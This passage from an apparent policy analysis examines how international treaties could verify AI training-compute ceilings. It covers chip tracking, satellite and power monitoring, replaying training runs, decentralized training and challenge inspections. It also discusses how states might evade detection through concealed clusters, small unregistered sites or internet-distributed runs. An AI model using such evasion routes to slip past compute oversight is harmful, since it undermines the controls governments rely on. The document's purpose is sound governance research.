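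training compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the chips' average speed over the run as a share of their rated speed. An H100's rated speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time. The table repeats the calculation for other ceilings, assuming about a kilowatt of power per chip.

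| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s that reach it in 90 days | H100s that reach it in a year | Power for the 90-day cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 325 | 80 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 800 | 3 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 8,000 | 33 MW |
| 10^27 | 325,000 | 80,000 | 325 MW |

The MIRI draft's registration limit of 16 H100s or their equivalent is based on the same arithmetic. Owners with more than that must keep their chips in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years (730 days) to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, which equals the chips' full rated speed at 16 bits. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same run would take about five years in 16-bit arithmetic and two and a half in 8-bit. Either way, an owner below the limit would need years to train a model that broke the ceiling.

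With a higher ceiling, governments could allow much larger unregistered clusters and keep the same margin. If the ceiling were 10^27 FLOP, they could set the limit at 16,000 H100s, because a cluster of that size would also need two years to reach the ceiling under the draft's assumptions.

Scher and colleagues admit that the 16-chip limit will be hard to enforce. They think governments can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect finding them to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals.

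### Finding the chips and the buildings

Other states would naturally start with sales records, because few companies make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor.

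Chips sold before the treaty are harder to trace. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt, so they would be hard to hide. But a secret project would need only a few hundred to pass 10^24 FLOP.

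Investigators can also look for the buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s uses around 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They warn that their 10,000-chip threshold for detection rests on this single study and intelligence agencies may do better.

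Electricity records are similarly limited as evidence of AI training. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but it could come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. A load of 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 chips, is typical of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, would take eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. It would reach 10^26 in under ten months and 10^24 in less than three days. Satellites could give other states plenty of warning under Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, but almost none under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24. This assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owners actively conceal them, and a site at the top of that range could exceed even Aguirre's ceiling within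 ten months.

Finding unreported clusters also takes time. Article V of the draft gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s and move it to a declared facility. Under the plan in the draft's appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take two years. By the draft's figures, 100 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days, so the owner of an unreported cluster that size could finish a forbidden run before anyone found it.

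### From a building to a number of operations

A government that finds a data centre still doesn't know how much computing went into any one model. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could carry out 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, that is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The site's owner could spend a month training 460 models at the 10^24 ceiling, or one model at 460 times the ceiling. The building would look the same from a satellite in both cases, so a ceiling in FLOP needs other evidence that distinguishes them.

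*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as the operator described it, that this work was lawful, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres remain hidden. A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever part inspectors checked least well, so success at three would be of little use if the fourth failed.

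Inspectors could check declared work by repeating some of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors would choose a few intervals, rerun the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and see whether it produced the next copy. They would then add up the computing in all the declared work and compare it with what power meters or other sensors suggest the chips could have done. A large gap would suggest that the operator had left something out. If a treaty counted a model's whole ancestry, inspectors would also need these records for every earlier stage.

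Baker and colleagues think states could eventually make this work, but parts of it need research. Inspectors would need better ways to spot code and data designed to fool them when they repeat only part of the computation, and better estimates of how much computing a given power reading implies. They would also need a small computer cluster that both governments trusted, because the developer's model and data would have to pass through it.

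*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another approach, a system that computes a short digital fingerprint of all traffic into and out of a data centre and records the time. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. This could help establish what ran there, but someone would still have to decide whether it was lawful.

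The most direct solution would be a chip that counts its own operations. H100s already have performance counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and a hostile owner might be able to tamper with them through the chip's firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even then, somebody would have to link each chip's count to a particular model.

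The table combines the assessments of Baker and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production and sales records | Who bought chips, and how many | Usable now, with gaps for old and smuggled chips |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 MW | Usable now |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Usable now, but can't identify AI training alone |
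| Cloud companies' billing records | Chip-hours per customer | Usable now if the company cooperates |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips are training a model | 95 per cent accurate in one set of tests; unproven against deliberate disguise |
| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Needs development |
| Repeated training and power sensors | Whether declared work is genuine and complete | Needs development |
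| Secure counters on chips | Operations performed by each chip | Needs years of development and deployment |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret sites and false declarations | Usable now, but of uncertain reliability |

The methods that are ready mostly find chips and buildings. Those that would measure a particular training run mostly aren't.

Measurement error is a bigger problem for a low ceiling. A site with 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of that, the missing 1 per cent would be 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for twelve runs at a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. To rule out even one such run, they would have to get the missing share below 0.08 per cent. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, they could miss a tenth of the site's computing and still know that the missing part was too small for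 a violation on its own.

Baker and colleagues designed their framework for large projects, which they define as those using thousands of high-end chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times MIRI's ceiling. They chose that scale partly because sampling and approximate measurements make small violations hard to distinguish from noise. Their cautious optimism therefore applies to ceilings well above 10^24 FLOP.

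The MIRI draft tries to avoid measuring every operation by treating most training in declared data centres as forbidden unless inspectors have approved it. Inspectors can then often do a simpler check, which is whether the chips are training a model at all. Training large models usually needs much faster connections between chips than running them does, so the draft allows limits on those connections.

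Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because much of it consists of generating answers. In training INTELLECT-2, the American company Prime Intellect used about four times as much computing to generate practice answers as to update the model's parameters. The computers that generate answers can also use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they can work over slow connections. Inspectors could still look for the computing that updates the parameters, but there would be less of it to find.

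If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. Anyone can check that a data centre is off, so a shutdown is a dependable last resort. It is also expensive, and the parties might have to use it often in the treaty's first years, while better methods are being developed.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers can train a model in more than one place. Google DeepMind used several data centres for its first Gemini model, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though it isn't clear how many or how far apart they were. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* says the later models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 were also trained across several clusters. One motive is electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites projections that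 the largest runs will need five gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to supply at a single location.

Decentralized training doesn't make the data centers much harder to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, averaging more than 800 megawatts each. But inspectors would have to combine records from all twelve to calculate the model's total training compute. If the sites were in different countries, several governments would each hold part of those records.

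Training over the ordinary internet threatens detection more, since each site can be small. Slow connections are the main obstacle, because in ordinary training all the chips exchange their adjustments after every step. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, and at that speed the exchanges for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years. A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are combined. Its inventors trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

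Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs over the internet used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest frontier runs. Their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that their organisers will find enough chips this decade. The method also becomes less efficient as more participants join. Epoch roughly extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute for the same result.

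That is reassuring for a ceiling near the frontier but not for one at 10^24 FLOP. The largest run in Epoch's list was already at 60 per cent of MIRI's ceiling, and at twentyfold growth a year the record would have passed it within about two months. Templar, the largest active network Epoch found in December 2025, was averaging 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that rate it would reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days and 10^27 in 35 years.

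Templar is easy to find because it operates openly. Other states worry about a secret government project, which would probably avoid strangers' computers and use the government's own small sites. There is no public evidence that any government has trained a large model this way.

The technique is still improving. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that needs far less bandwidth than ordinary training and is less disrupted when machines fail. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and the model scored about as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre.

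Those speeds make it hard to define a cluster. The MIRI draft treats chips in different places as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits a second, which inspectors could measure. It also covers any chips connected to work together, however slow the link. To apply that second test, a government needs to know what the chips are doing, and nobody monitors clusters below the limit. The draft therefore relies mainly on its ban on research into scattered training, but the ban comes too late for methods that researchers have already published.

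### Inspections and informants

When technical methods leave doubt, inspectors have to visit in person. The MIRI draft lets any party request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host country must then open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

The draft also requires the whole Executive Council to consent to an inspection. The Council at first consists of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, but other states would still learn less from a veto than from an inspection.

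The United States and the Soviet Union argued over the number of inspections in early 1963, when they were discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors might need to visit the site, but a visit was also a chance to spy. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left underground tests lawful. According to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

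Twenty inspections a year might settle doubts about large data centres, but they couldn't substitute for a search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, which is large enough to hold 100 H100s. If 1,000 of them were in one country, visiting each once at that rate would take 50 years. Inspectors would need a good reason to choose a site, and for sites below 10 megawatts that reason would most likely come from a person.

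The draft therefore offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, and forbids governments to punish them. Baker and colleagues rate such programmes as simple enough to start now, but think their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. DeepSeek-V3's training run used about three times the compute that MIRI's ceiling allows, and its technical report lists 199 authors. A project that copied published methods could manage with far fewer people. Smaller projects can break a lower ceiling, so informants are less likely and the buildings are harder to see.

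The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a closer precedent for counting compute. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but they were estimating the size of explosions from distant seismic signals, which are stronger in some kinds of rock than in others. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on ways to measure each other's larger tests on site. A government that estimates FLOP from a data centre's electricity use faces a similar problem, because it has to guess the chips' utilisation. The 1990 solution suggests that rivals can agree on how to measure compute, though agreement on nuclear tests took 16 years. Instruments in a data centre might also record a company's most valuable work, whereas the treaty's instruments measured explosions at remote test sites.

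### What inspectors would learn besides the count

The War on the Rocks article argues that this conflict gets worse as verification improves. To show that a run stayed below a threshold, a state might have to reveal how many chips it has, how it connects them, how heavily it uses them and what they are training. A rival could use this to work out how fast the state could mobilise its computing in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A rival that combined even summary figures with satellite images and job advertisements might learn how often a laboratory runs experiments. Better AI would let the rival extract more from the same records, including records it had stored years earlier.

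The article tests this argument on a milder agreement than a ceiling, in which the two countries declare and monitor large training runs but don't forbid them. The article assumes that both want warning of what the other is doing. A country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would not want this. A ceiling would require the leader to give up that advantage as well as the secrecy around it.

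The usual reply is that governments already regulate and inspect many goods, and chips needn't be very different. Scher and colleagues point out that American slaughterhouses must have a government inspector present to operate, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Governments already license exports of AI chips, and cloud companies record their customers' usage for billing.

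This is a good reply for sales and inventories. A register of chips reveals much less than a record of their use, and Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The reply is weaker for inspections inside a data centre. A meat inspector works for the same government that governs the slaughterhouse, while the agreement would send inspectors from a rival state. The International Atomic Energy Agency does place cameras and seals in foreign nuclear facilities, but it is looking for a material it can weigh, and its cameras needn't record how an operator designs its reactor.

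Engineers might reduce the conflict with "confidential computing", in which two parties put encrypted data into a protected chip that runs a program both have approved and releases only the result. Inspectors could learn that a run had stayed below 10^24 FLOP without seeing the model or the training data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version with Anthropic for safety tests. However, Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and the War on the Rocks article says it is conjecture whether any method of revealing only the result would hold up against a hostile state.

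Military computing is the hardest case to verify. The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, and the two governments would probably insist on that. But a government that intended to cheat could train a model above the ceiling at such a site, where inspectors would depend most on the methods that aren't ready.
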